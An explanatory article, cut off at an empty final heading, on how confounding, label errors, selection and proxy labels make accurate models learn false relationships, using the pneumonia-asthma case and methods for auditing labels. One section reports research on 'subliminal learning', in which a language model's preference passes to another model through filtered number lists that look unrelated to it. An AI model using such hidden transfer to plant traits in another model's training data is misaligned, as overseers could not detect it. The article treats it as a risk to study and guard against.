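# Accurate models that misrepresent real relationships: how flaws in training data enter learned weights, and how to detect them

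## What a trained model learns and what its accuracy measures

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a guess about something unknown. It may compute a patient's chance of death from age and blood tests, or identify the animal in a photograph from the pixels. In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers in the formula until the guesses agree with a large set of recorded cases, and the builders then test the model on cases they kept aside. A model can pass this test and still contain relationships that are false outside the dataset, because the cases kept aside usually come from the same records and share their flaws. Anyone who wants to act on such a model or learn from it has to find out whether the relationships it learned are true, as well as whether it predicts accurately.

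### A model with three inputs

Suppose a hospital wants a model to estimate the chance that a patient with pneumonia will die. The model's features, or measured inputs, are the patient's age, whether the patient is breathing fast, and whether the patient has a history of asthma. The label is the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict, here 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived. The label can be wrong, for example if a clerk enters the wrong outcome.

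Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. A weight is a number inside the model that training adjusts and that sets how strongly one quantity affects another. With numbers invented for illustration, the model might read:

log-odds of death = −2.2 + 0.4 × (decades of age above 65) + 0.9 × (fast breathing) − 0.3 × (asthma)

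The log-odds of an outcome are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 10% of patients die, the odds of death are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11, and the log-odds are about −2.2, which is the constant in the formula. Log-odds of zero mean that death and survival are equally likely, and negative log-odds mean that death is less likely. A log-odds score s converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s).

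A 75-year-old who is breathing fast and has no asthma scores −2.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 = −0.9, an estimated 29% chance of death. The same patient with asthma scores −1.2, or 23%. For a 65-year-old with normal breathing, asthma lowers the estimate from 10% to 7.6%. The asthma weight of −0.3 multiplies the odds of death by 0.74 for every patient with asthma, but the change in percentage points depends on the patient's estimated risk without asthma.

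Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and this measure is the loss. Logistic regression usually takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the patient with a 29% estimate dies, the loss is 1.24; if the patient survives, it is 0.34. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many times over the training cases. (Statistical software often reaches the same minimum by faster routes.) For logistic regression the step from a single patient is simple:

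change in weight = − (step size) × (predicted probability − label) × (feature value)

If an asthmatic patient with an estimated 23% risk of death survives, training lowers the asthma weight by 0.23 times the step size, and if the patient dies, training raises it by 0.77 times the step size. Patients without asthma don't change this weight because their value for the feature is zero. The changes cancel out, and the weight settles, when the predicted deaths among asthmatic patients add up to the recorded deaths among them. If asthmatic patients in the records died less often than their other features would suggest, the weight comes out negative whatever the reason for their survival, because the calculation doesn't include that reason.

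A neural network trains in the same way but has layers of intermediate sums between the features and the answer. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used a network that is tiny by present standards, with 63 inputs, eight intermediate units and about 600 weights, but they still warned that it is hard to inspect a trained network and see what it has learned. Asthma has no single weight in such a model because it feeds into all eight units, each of which combines it with the other inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

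### What a held-out score measures

A model with enough weights can memorise its training cases, so its score on those cases proves little. Builders therefore report held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases from the same source that were kept out of training. Cooper and colleagues had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. They randomly picked 9,847 for training and kept 4,352 for testing. A good score on the test set shows that the model did more than memorise and would probably do well on other patients from those hospitals in those years. But the same doctors treated the patients in both sets and the same staff coded their charts, so anything peculiar about the care or the coding is in both sets.

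Accuracy can also make a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. In the rule-learning part of the same project, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained sets of if-then rules to sort patients into low and high risk (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). Their most accurate rule set was right for 89.9% of the test patients, but it labelled 98.9% of them low risk and caught only 29 of the 451 who died. Labelling every patient low risk would have been right for 89.6%. The doctors on the project wanted the death rate among patients labelled low risk to be no more than about 1%. A rule set that met this standard was right for only 44.6% of patients because it labelled so many survivors high risk, which is a much less dangerous error than labelling a patient who will die low risk.

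For this reason, medical studies often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC deals with the problem of rare outcomes, but it is still measured on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, so, like accuracy, it misses flaws that the two share.

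### The pneumonia models and the asthma rule

The project behind these studies, Cost-Effective HealthCare at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Rich Caruana helped train its neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that these networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other, which had 14,199 patients, it led by about 0.02.

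The larger gap should be interpreted with some care. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) was a smaller study of 2,287 patients, and its models predicted death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care, rather than death alone. The logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 on the full 1,601, a drop that Cooper and colleagues thought might come from the way they selected its variables. The networks did lead, but usually by little. In the 2005 study the rule-based system scored 0.851, close to the network's 0.863, and in the 1997 comparison all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

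They stopped because one of the rule-based models, trained on the same kind of data, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals treat them as high-risk on arrival and often send them straight to intensive care. This early treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

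The project planned to use its models to decide which patients to send home. Using a model that gives asthmatic patients a low risk would mean withholding the care that had kept them alive. The plan depended on an assumption, stated in the 1997 study, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The study had to assume this because its records covered only admitted patients. The assumption is likely to fail for asthmatic patients, and no score on the 4,352 test patients could have shown this, because all of them had been admitted.

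We know of the asthma rule from Caruana's recollections, and the 1995 and 1997 papers do not print it. The doctors' explanation for it is plausible, but nobody tested it by comparing asthmatic patients who received different care. The claim that the neural networks had also learned the pattern is an inference from the rules, since nobody could read the pattern directly from the networks. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 in the same 14,199 records using a different method.

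Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have corrected what the network learned about asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or dropping the feature. The team was more worried about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, for example, a network could learn that pregnancy is protective, and nobody would know. So the team chose logistic regression, despite its lower AUC. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in one visible weight, which the team could change from negative to zero or positive.

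### A model whose terms people can edit

By 2015 it was no longer necessary to give up accuracy in order to read the model. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up one contribution per feature on the log-odds scale, but each contribution may follow a curve of any shape instead of a straight line:

log-odds = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

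The fullest version of the model also included ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, for a total of 56 terms. It reached an AUC of 0.858 on the held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and is hard to read. The differences are small, but the readable model did at least as well as the opaque ones.

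A doctor can look at every term as a graph. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as in the 1990s. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation before anyone used those terms. If the team had repaired only the asthma problem in the neural network, the other two problems would probably have remained.

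Other graphs showed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero. The age curve stayed low until 50 and climbed steeply from the late sixties, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The authors thought the first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might be an accident of the fitting. An apparent drop in risk after 100 was probably an accident too, since so few patients were that old.

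The model is easy to edit because it only adds its terms together. Its builders centre each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the general level of predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for such edits, which the researchers and a physician tried on this same pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk, and smoothed the sudden rise in the age curve between 81 and 87. They called the asthma edit conservative because the true risk is arguably above average.

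Setting a term to zero after training is different from removing its feature before training. In his slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana insists that the offending features must stay in the model. If the model is trained without the asthma column, it can learn part of the same pattern through related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, which makes the pattern harder to find.

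### Three questions

The asthma case raises three questions that are easy to confuse when looking at a single accuracy figure: whether the model predicts well, what it computes, and whether that computation matches how the world works.

Testing a model on held-out cases measures how well it predicts new cases from the same source, and the Pittsburgh networks did well on this test. Finding out what a model computes requires examining its weights, rules or curves, and nobody could do this for the networks. The additive model's terms can be read directly, so anyone can check how much it lowers the predicted risk of asthmatic patients. Neither held-out accuracy nor inspection of the model shows what asthma does to a person with pneumonia. The team could doubt the rule without any medical training, but the explanation came from the doctors, who knew facts about treatment that were not among the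 features.

It is easy to confuse how a model makes predictions with how the world works, especially when the model is readable. Caruana and colleagues warn against this in their paper. Their graphs describe exactly how the model reaches its predictions, but the model relies on correlations, and some graphs would change if the builders added or removed features and trained it again. Researchers disagree about how much a high score should count as evidence about the world, but in this case the score would not have exposed the error.

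### Two senses of a real relationship

The doctors thought that the asthma rule described a true pattern. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen wrong things that are nonetheless "statistically true in the data". He gave no count to support this sweeping claim, but his distinction between what is wrong and what is statistically true is sound. It rests on two meanings of "real relationship".

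A relationship is real in one sense if the association holds in the population of interest. For example, among pneumonia patients who receive the usual hospital care, those with asthma die less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found a similar pattern in 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The stable asthma group had only 125 patients, and the rates are unadjusted, so differences in age or other illnesses could explain the gap. Admission to intensive care cannot explain it, because everyone in the study had already been admitted.

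In the other sense, a relationship is real if it is a causal effect, meaning that changing one thing would change the outcome while everything else stayed the same. The doctors were confident that, given the same care, asthma makes a patient with pneumonia less likely to survive. The comparison has to hold care fixed because asthma leads to better care, which improves the outcome. Associations can also differ from causal effects because of confounders, which influence both a feature and the outcome, and because of how cases enter a dataset.

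A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Of the asthmatic patients, 8% die under the intensive care they usually get, and 20% would die under ordinary care. A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature would learn a weight of −0.35, which reproduces the 8% in the records. If both groups received ordinary care, the weight would be +0.70. Replacing the first weight with the second would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home, but would worsen its held-out score. The average loss on asthmatic test patients would rise from 0.28 to 0.33, because those patients did receive intensive care and most of them lived.

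Which of the two weights is correct depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting how many of its customers will die of pneumonia under current care should keep the negative weight, as Caruana points out, because its forecasts would be worse without it. A hospital deciding whom to admit is about to change that care, so the negative weight is wrong for that purpose.

More data of the same kind would not help the hospital. In a 2024 interview, Caruana gave the example of a clinic that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. Its records include no patients with the condition who went without aspirin, so no model can learn from them what would have happened without it. The cleanest remedy for the pneumonia models would have been a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital. Cooper and colleagues considered this in 1997 but ruled it out as unethical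 because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

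## Checking the labels: how recording errors become weights

The asthma rule was misleading even though, as far as anyone knows, the hospitals recorded the deaths correctly. In other datasets, the labels themselves are wrong. Labels are the first thing to check because training fits the weights to them, right or wrong. The effect of label errors on the weights depends mostly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

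### Random errors

Suppose a clerk flips each yes-or-no label with probability r, whoever the patient is. If a patient's true probability of death is p, a death can enter the records in two ways. The patient dies and the clerk records it correctly, which has probability (1 − r)p, or the patient survives and the clerk gets it wrong, which has probability r(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

recorded probability of death = r + (1 − 2r)p

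A model that averages over many similar patients learns this quantity instead of p. With r = 0.1, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and the log-odds fall from 4.60 to 2.11. A true probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the decision boundary, the point at which the model switches from one answer to the other, doesn't move. As long as r is below 0.5 and there are enough data, a model that only picks the more likely answer will pick the same one it would have picked with correct labels.

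The weights do change. For the 65-year-old in the earlier example, the recorded risk would rise from 10% to 18% without asthma and from 7.6% to 16% with it, and the asthma weight would shrink from −0.30 to about −0.14. No recorded risk could be below 10%, so a hospital that wanted to send home only patients with a risk of about 1% would find none. Anyone who knows r can recover the true risk p, since p = (recorded probability − r) / (1 − 2r), but r has to come from a separate check of the labels.

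### Errors that depend on the group

Now suppose the clerks record every survival correctly but only 70% of the deaths in one group of patients, perhaps because some of them go home to die. The group's true risk, p, is the same as everyone else's, but its recorded risk is 0.7p. Where p is 0.5, the recorded risk is 0.35, and the log-odds drop from 0 to −0.62. A logistic regression with a feature for the group would learn a weight of about −0.62, when the correct weight is 0. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.

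The distortion also grows with the risk, from −0.39 where the true risk is 10% to −1.67 where it is 90%. A model flexible enough to fit this pattern will also wrongly learn that age and other risk factors matter less in this group than elsewhere. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a simulation with under-recorded deaths in which a small clinical network learned log-odds that were 1.60 too low for the affected subgroup.

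Real records contain errors like this. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and are more accurate for some racial groups than others. If a hospital defines respiratory failure by an oximeter reading, the instrument's error becomes a label error that depends on race.

### Errors in a feature

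Noise in a feature works differently. Suppose the outcome rises by b for each unit of x, and the dataset contains x plus random measurement noise. In a linear regression with one feature, the weight is the covariance of feature and outcome divided by the variance of the feature. The noise leaves the covariance alone but adds to the variance, so:

learned weight = b × var(x) / (var(x) + var(noise))

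If the random noise in an input x has half the standard deviation of x, the weight on x shrinks to 80% of its true value. Random noise in a numerical outcome, such as blood pressure, leaves the weight correct on average but less precise. Errors in yes-or-no labels also bias the weight, because they can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, which pulls every probability towards the middle.

Noise in one feature can also give a false weight to features correlated with it. Suppose x has a true weight of 1, and a second feature has no influence of its own but has a correlation of 0.5 with x. Both have the same variance, and only x has the noise just described. A regression on both features then gives x a weight of 0.75 and the second feature a weight of 0.125, because the second feature supplies some of the information about x that the noise obscured. If a hospital measures the severity of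 an illness badly, anything that correlates with severity may look like a cause of death.

### When networks memorise wrong labels

The formulas so far assume that the model averages over similar cases, but a large network can also store a wrong answer for a single case. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but it scored 9.8% on test images, about what guessing would give. A larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

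Most datasets have mostly correct labels, and later work studied this case. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) trained a network of about 670,000 weights on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 20% of which were given a random wrong label. After five passes through the data, the network predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 97.3% around the sixth pass. By pass 200, the network had memorised 98% of the wrong labels and its test accuracy had fallen to 85.5%.

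The same network averages the errors out early in training and memorises them later, so stopping early keeps the better version. Choosing when to stop doesn't require clean labels. Baygorrea and Gomes scored the network after each training pass on 1,000 held-out images whose labels had the same random errors, and at noise rates up to 60% the pass they chose was within half a percentage point of the best.

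Early stopping helps less with systematic errors. In another experiment, the researchers labelled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up. After a single pass, the network made this mistake on 21% of the mislabelled images and about 19% of all images of the same digits. It had hardly begun to memorise individual images but was already applying the labelling error as a rule. When the researchers gave every training image a wrong digit, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the correct digit.

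Networks do not always learn the correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that networks memorised wrong labels slightly faster when each update used the whole dataset instead of a small batch. This happened both on MNIST and on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by 113. They attribute it to mislabelled cases, which can push the weights more strongly than correct ones. Many cleaning methods assume the opposite. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the usual rule, which treats cases with a persistently small loss as correctly labelled. The rule works well when errors are random and batches are small. Under those conditions, a related score from the first ten passes separated wrong labels from right ones on MNIST with an AUC of at least 0.977.

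Memorised errors don't necessarily destroy the other things a network has learned. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The models reproduced the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly. On the memorised sums, the researchers could still read the correct first digit from a middle layer about half the time, and the wrong digit replaced it only in the last layer. Liu and Lu used training data with 80% of the labels wrong. The weights of each hidden unit in their networks form waves, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect.

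Both tasks have an exact rule that a network can discover, which may be why the correct answer survives so well. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse as the share of errors rises, and on MNIST 20% did real harm. Limiting memorisation can help with messier data too. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, a penalty on memorisation reduced the fit to the wrong labels but not to the right ones, and that test accuracy was highest at that setting.

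### Labels that record the wrong thing

Correctly recorded labels can still be wrong for the purpose. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that used each patient's predicted future health care costs as a measure of need. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

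The cause was unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so they have higher costs. If a group spends 70% as much as other patients with the same illnesses, its members have to be about 43% sicker to get the same predicted cost. The model can also give weight to any feature that signals access to care, such as insurance, even if that feature is unrelated to illness.

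*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check, since it is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that their figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The size of the gap may therefore differ elsewhere, but the mechanism should operate wherever a label depends on access to a service as well as on need for it.

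### Labels produced by other models

Researchers increasingly use models to fill in labels that would be expensive to collect, such as the cause of death in a written report. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) show that accurate predictions can still give wrong answers about relationships. In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of ten independent features plus noise, so each feature has a true weight of 1. They trained a random forest on nine of the features and used its predictions in place of the outcome. The predictions were good, but regressing them on the tenth feature gave a weight near zero rather than 1. If the labelling model leaves out a relationship, no later analysis of its labels can recover it.

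Predicted labels also make results look too certain. When the random forest used only the first two features, the first feature's weight was about right, but its confidence interval was much too narrow. The predictions left out most of the variation in the real outcomes, so they lay closer to the fitted line than the real outcomes did.

The same paper gives an example from Florida's voter records, which include each voter's self-reported race. Salerno and colleagues guessed race from surnames and used the guesses to estimate turnout in 2008. For the "Other" category, the guesses were 96% accurate, yet the estimated turnout was 62.1% instead of 63.8%. The accuracy was high only because the group is small. The AUC for that category was 0.52, barely better than chance.

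The remedy is to collect true labels for a small random sample and measure the error there. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, computes an estimate from predicted labels and then corrects it by the error measured in the sample. Suppose a model finds a disease in 20% of 10,000 patient charts. In a separate random sample of 500, doctors find it in 25% and the model in 21%. The corrected estimate is 20% + (25% − 21%) = 24%. The method is valid even if the model is poor, although better predictions give narrower confidence intervals. It requires that the sample comes from the same population as the other charts and that the doctors' labels are correct.

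### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models now write much of the data that other models train on, and this data can pass on more than the content of the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's preferences can pass to another model through data that seem unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to love cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model then trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

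Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Then a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, even on lists of numbers, also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, and the student picks up the preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found none when the teacher and student came from different model families. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

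A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small language models and counted the students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some preferences also transferred between models with different architectures.

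Other conditions are less settled. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, 50% of the student model's answers named wolves when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only 13% did when the test had no such instruction. The rate before training was 9%.

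Researchers also disagree about what carries the signal. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers in the teacher's replies destroys the signal, which suggests that their order is essential. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can also pass through the scores that one model gives to another's answers during training, but only for some pairs of traits.

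These experiments used artificial preferences, and the effect is too fragile to assume in any given dataset. Still, reading the labels cannot rule it out, since the lists contain nothing suspicious. It makes sense to record which model produced each label and to choose a labeling model from a different family than the model in training, which should weaken any transfer.

### How to audit labels

The simplest check is to have two people label the same cases independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of yes-or-no cases, so the rate of disagreement can be used to estimate the error rate r. A majority vote of three such people is wrong 2.8% of the time. These calculations fail if the annotators share a source of error. If a chart omits a patient's death, every clerk who relies on it will record that the patient survived,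 so adding more clerks doesn't help.

Relabelling everything is expensive, so it helps to know where to look. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method that uses a model's own predictions to pick out suspicious labels:

1. Split the data into parts, train on all but one, and predict the part left out. Repeat until every case has predicted probabilities from a model that didn't train on it.
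2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the cases that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Flag a case if the model's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, take the most probable one.
4. Count the cases for each pair of recorded and likely class, to see which classes people confuse, and send the flagged cases to human reviewers.

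Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. If a photograph is labelled "fox" but the model gives 0.1 for fox and 0.9 for dog, it goes to the reviewers as a probable dog. If the model gives 0.3 for fox and 0.7 for dog, the photograph is not sent for review, because 0.7 is below the dog threshold, even though the model prefers dog. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many cases as belonging to classes the model is always confident about.

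Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets and showed flagged cases to five paid workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

| Dataset | Content | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
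| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
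| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the cases that the method didn't flag. But some of the labels counted as errors are not clearly wrong. Of the 2,916 on ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different label for 1,428. For most of the rest, they saw both objects in the picture or couldn't agree on an answer. Larger models reproduced the original mistakes more often than smaller ones, which suggests that many of the mistakes follow patterns a model can learn.

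The workers confirmed about half of the flags on average, but only a fifth on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the method's flags on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors people recognise. Deleting flagged cases without review would therefore remove many correctly labelled cases, often unusual ones. One false alarm was a photograph of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane, correctly labelled as an aeroplane.

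A more serious weakness for detecting false relationships is that confident learning assumes the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so a dog in the snow is as likely to be mislabeled "fox" as a dog on a sofa. The missing deaths break this assumption because they occur in only one group. Suppose a patient in that group had a 99% risk of dying and did die, but was recorded as a survivor. A model trained on those records gives such patients a 69% risk. If the threshold for deaths is 80%, the method misses the error. It would have flagged the same patient in any other group, where the model's estimate is 99%.

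Relabelling a random sample avoids this problem because the choice of cases doesn't depend on the model. A sample of 500 with a 3.3% error rate gives an estimate accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points. But a group that makes up 4% of the data contributes only about 20 cases, too few to reveal that clerks miss 30% of its deaths. The auditor therefore has to draw a separate sample from each group that matters. The reviewers also need information that the original clerks lacked. To find the missing deaths, they need to compare the hospital's records with a death register.

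## Checking how the data were gathered: where spurious correlations come from

A model can learn a false relationship from a dataset even when every label is correct. People choose which cases to include, what to measure and what equipment to use, and sometimes they write the cases themselves. Each of these steps can create a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the dataset but not where the model will be used.

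### A missing common cause

Suppose doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients. Each unit of dose raises a patient's later health score by 1 point, and each unit of severity lowers it by 3 points. For every extra unit of dose, patients are on average 0.5 units sicker. The dataset contains the dose, x, but not the severity, z:

health score = bx + cz, with b = 1 and c = −3

z = dx + variation unrelated to x, with d = 0.5

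Substituting the second line into the first gives (b + cd)x plus noise, so a linear regression on dose alone learns:

learned weight = b + cd = 1 + (−3 × 0.5) = −0.5

The drug helps, but its weight has the wrong sign because of omitted-variable bias. Like the negative asthma weight, this weight is useful for forecasts under current care but would mislead anyone choosing a treatment.

The error is cd, so an analyst can often work out its sign without measuring z. If sicker patients get more of the drug and severity harms health, cd is negative and the drug must be better than its weight suggests. The weight has the wrong sign only if cd is larger in magnitude than b and has the opposite sign.

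Adding severity to the model corrects the weight on dose only if severity is measured well. With the same noise and correlation as in the earlier example of a badly measured feature, the weight rises only to 0.625. The formula also gives the same result regardless of why z varies with x. Here severity influences the dose, whereas in the asthma case the illness led to the extra care, and distinguishing the two situations requires knowledge of the hospital.

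### Selecting the cases

Two unrelated traits can be strongly correlated in a dataset that leaves people out. For example, if two independent conditions, A and B, each affect 10% of 10,000 people, then 100 people have both, 900 have only A, 900 have only B and 8,100 have neither. A hospital admits all 1,900 people with at least one condition, and a researcher trains a model on its records.

Of the 1,000 admitted patients with A, 100 also have B, which is 10%. All 900 admitted patients without A have B, because people without A are admitted only if they have B. The rule "a patient has B if and only if they don't have A" is right for 1,800 of the 1,900 patients, or 95%, and it would do just as well on held-out patients from the same hospital. Among all 10,000 people, it is right for 18%.

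Selection is rarely this strict, but the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Write s for the share of each group that enters the dataset. The odds ratio, which is the odds of B among people with A divided by the odds of B among people without it, becomes:

odds ratio in the dataset = true odds ratio × (s for both × s for neither) / (s for only A × s for only B)

If the hospital also admits 1% of the people with neither condition, the odds ratio falls from 1 to 0.01. A logistic regression would then give A a weight of −4.6, the natural logarithm of 0.01, when the correct weight is 0. If admission depends on only one of the two conditions, the factor is 1 and this weight is correct. The pneumonia records in the first section covered only admitted patients, so if hospitals admitted asthmatic patients with milder pneumonia, selection would have made asthma look even more protective.

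### Devices, sites and backgrounds

A specialist hospital and a general hospital each contribute 1,000 scans. At the specialist hospital 80% of the patients have the disease, and at the general hospital 20% do. The hospitals use different scanners, which leave slightly different traces in the image. A model that predicts disease from these traces alone is right 80% of the time and has an AUC of 0.8.

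Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would expose this model. It gives every patient at the same hospital the same score, so the AUC drops to 0.5. Accuracy would still be 80% at both hospitals, because the model calls every patient at the specialist hospital diseased and every patient at the general hospital healthy. Researchers have found models that used such traces in chest X-rays, and one that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

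Backgrounds can have the same effect. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses several standard test datasets with known flaws of this kind. In one of them, Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with whether the background is land or water.

Spurious correlations can enter a dataset without anyone planting them. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) compared the cars in five collections of photographs. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe other objects often hid part of the car. They attribute such differences to the sources of the pictures, photographers' preferences, and inconsistent labels.

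Torralba and Efros also point to a less obvious source, the pictures that do not show the object. A model learns what a car is partly from examples of what is not a car, and no dataset can include everything that isn't one. They trained detectors for cars and people on six datasets, each with its own negative examples, and then tested them with negatives pooled from all six. For three of the datasets, performance fell by about 20%. The detectors had apparently learned to distinguish cars and people from the other things in their own dataset, which is an easier task.

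### Habits of the people who write the examples

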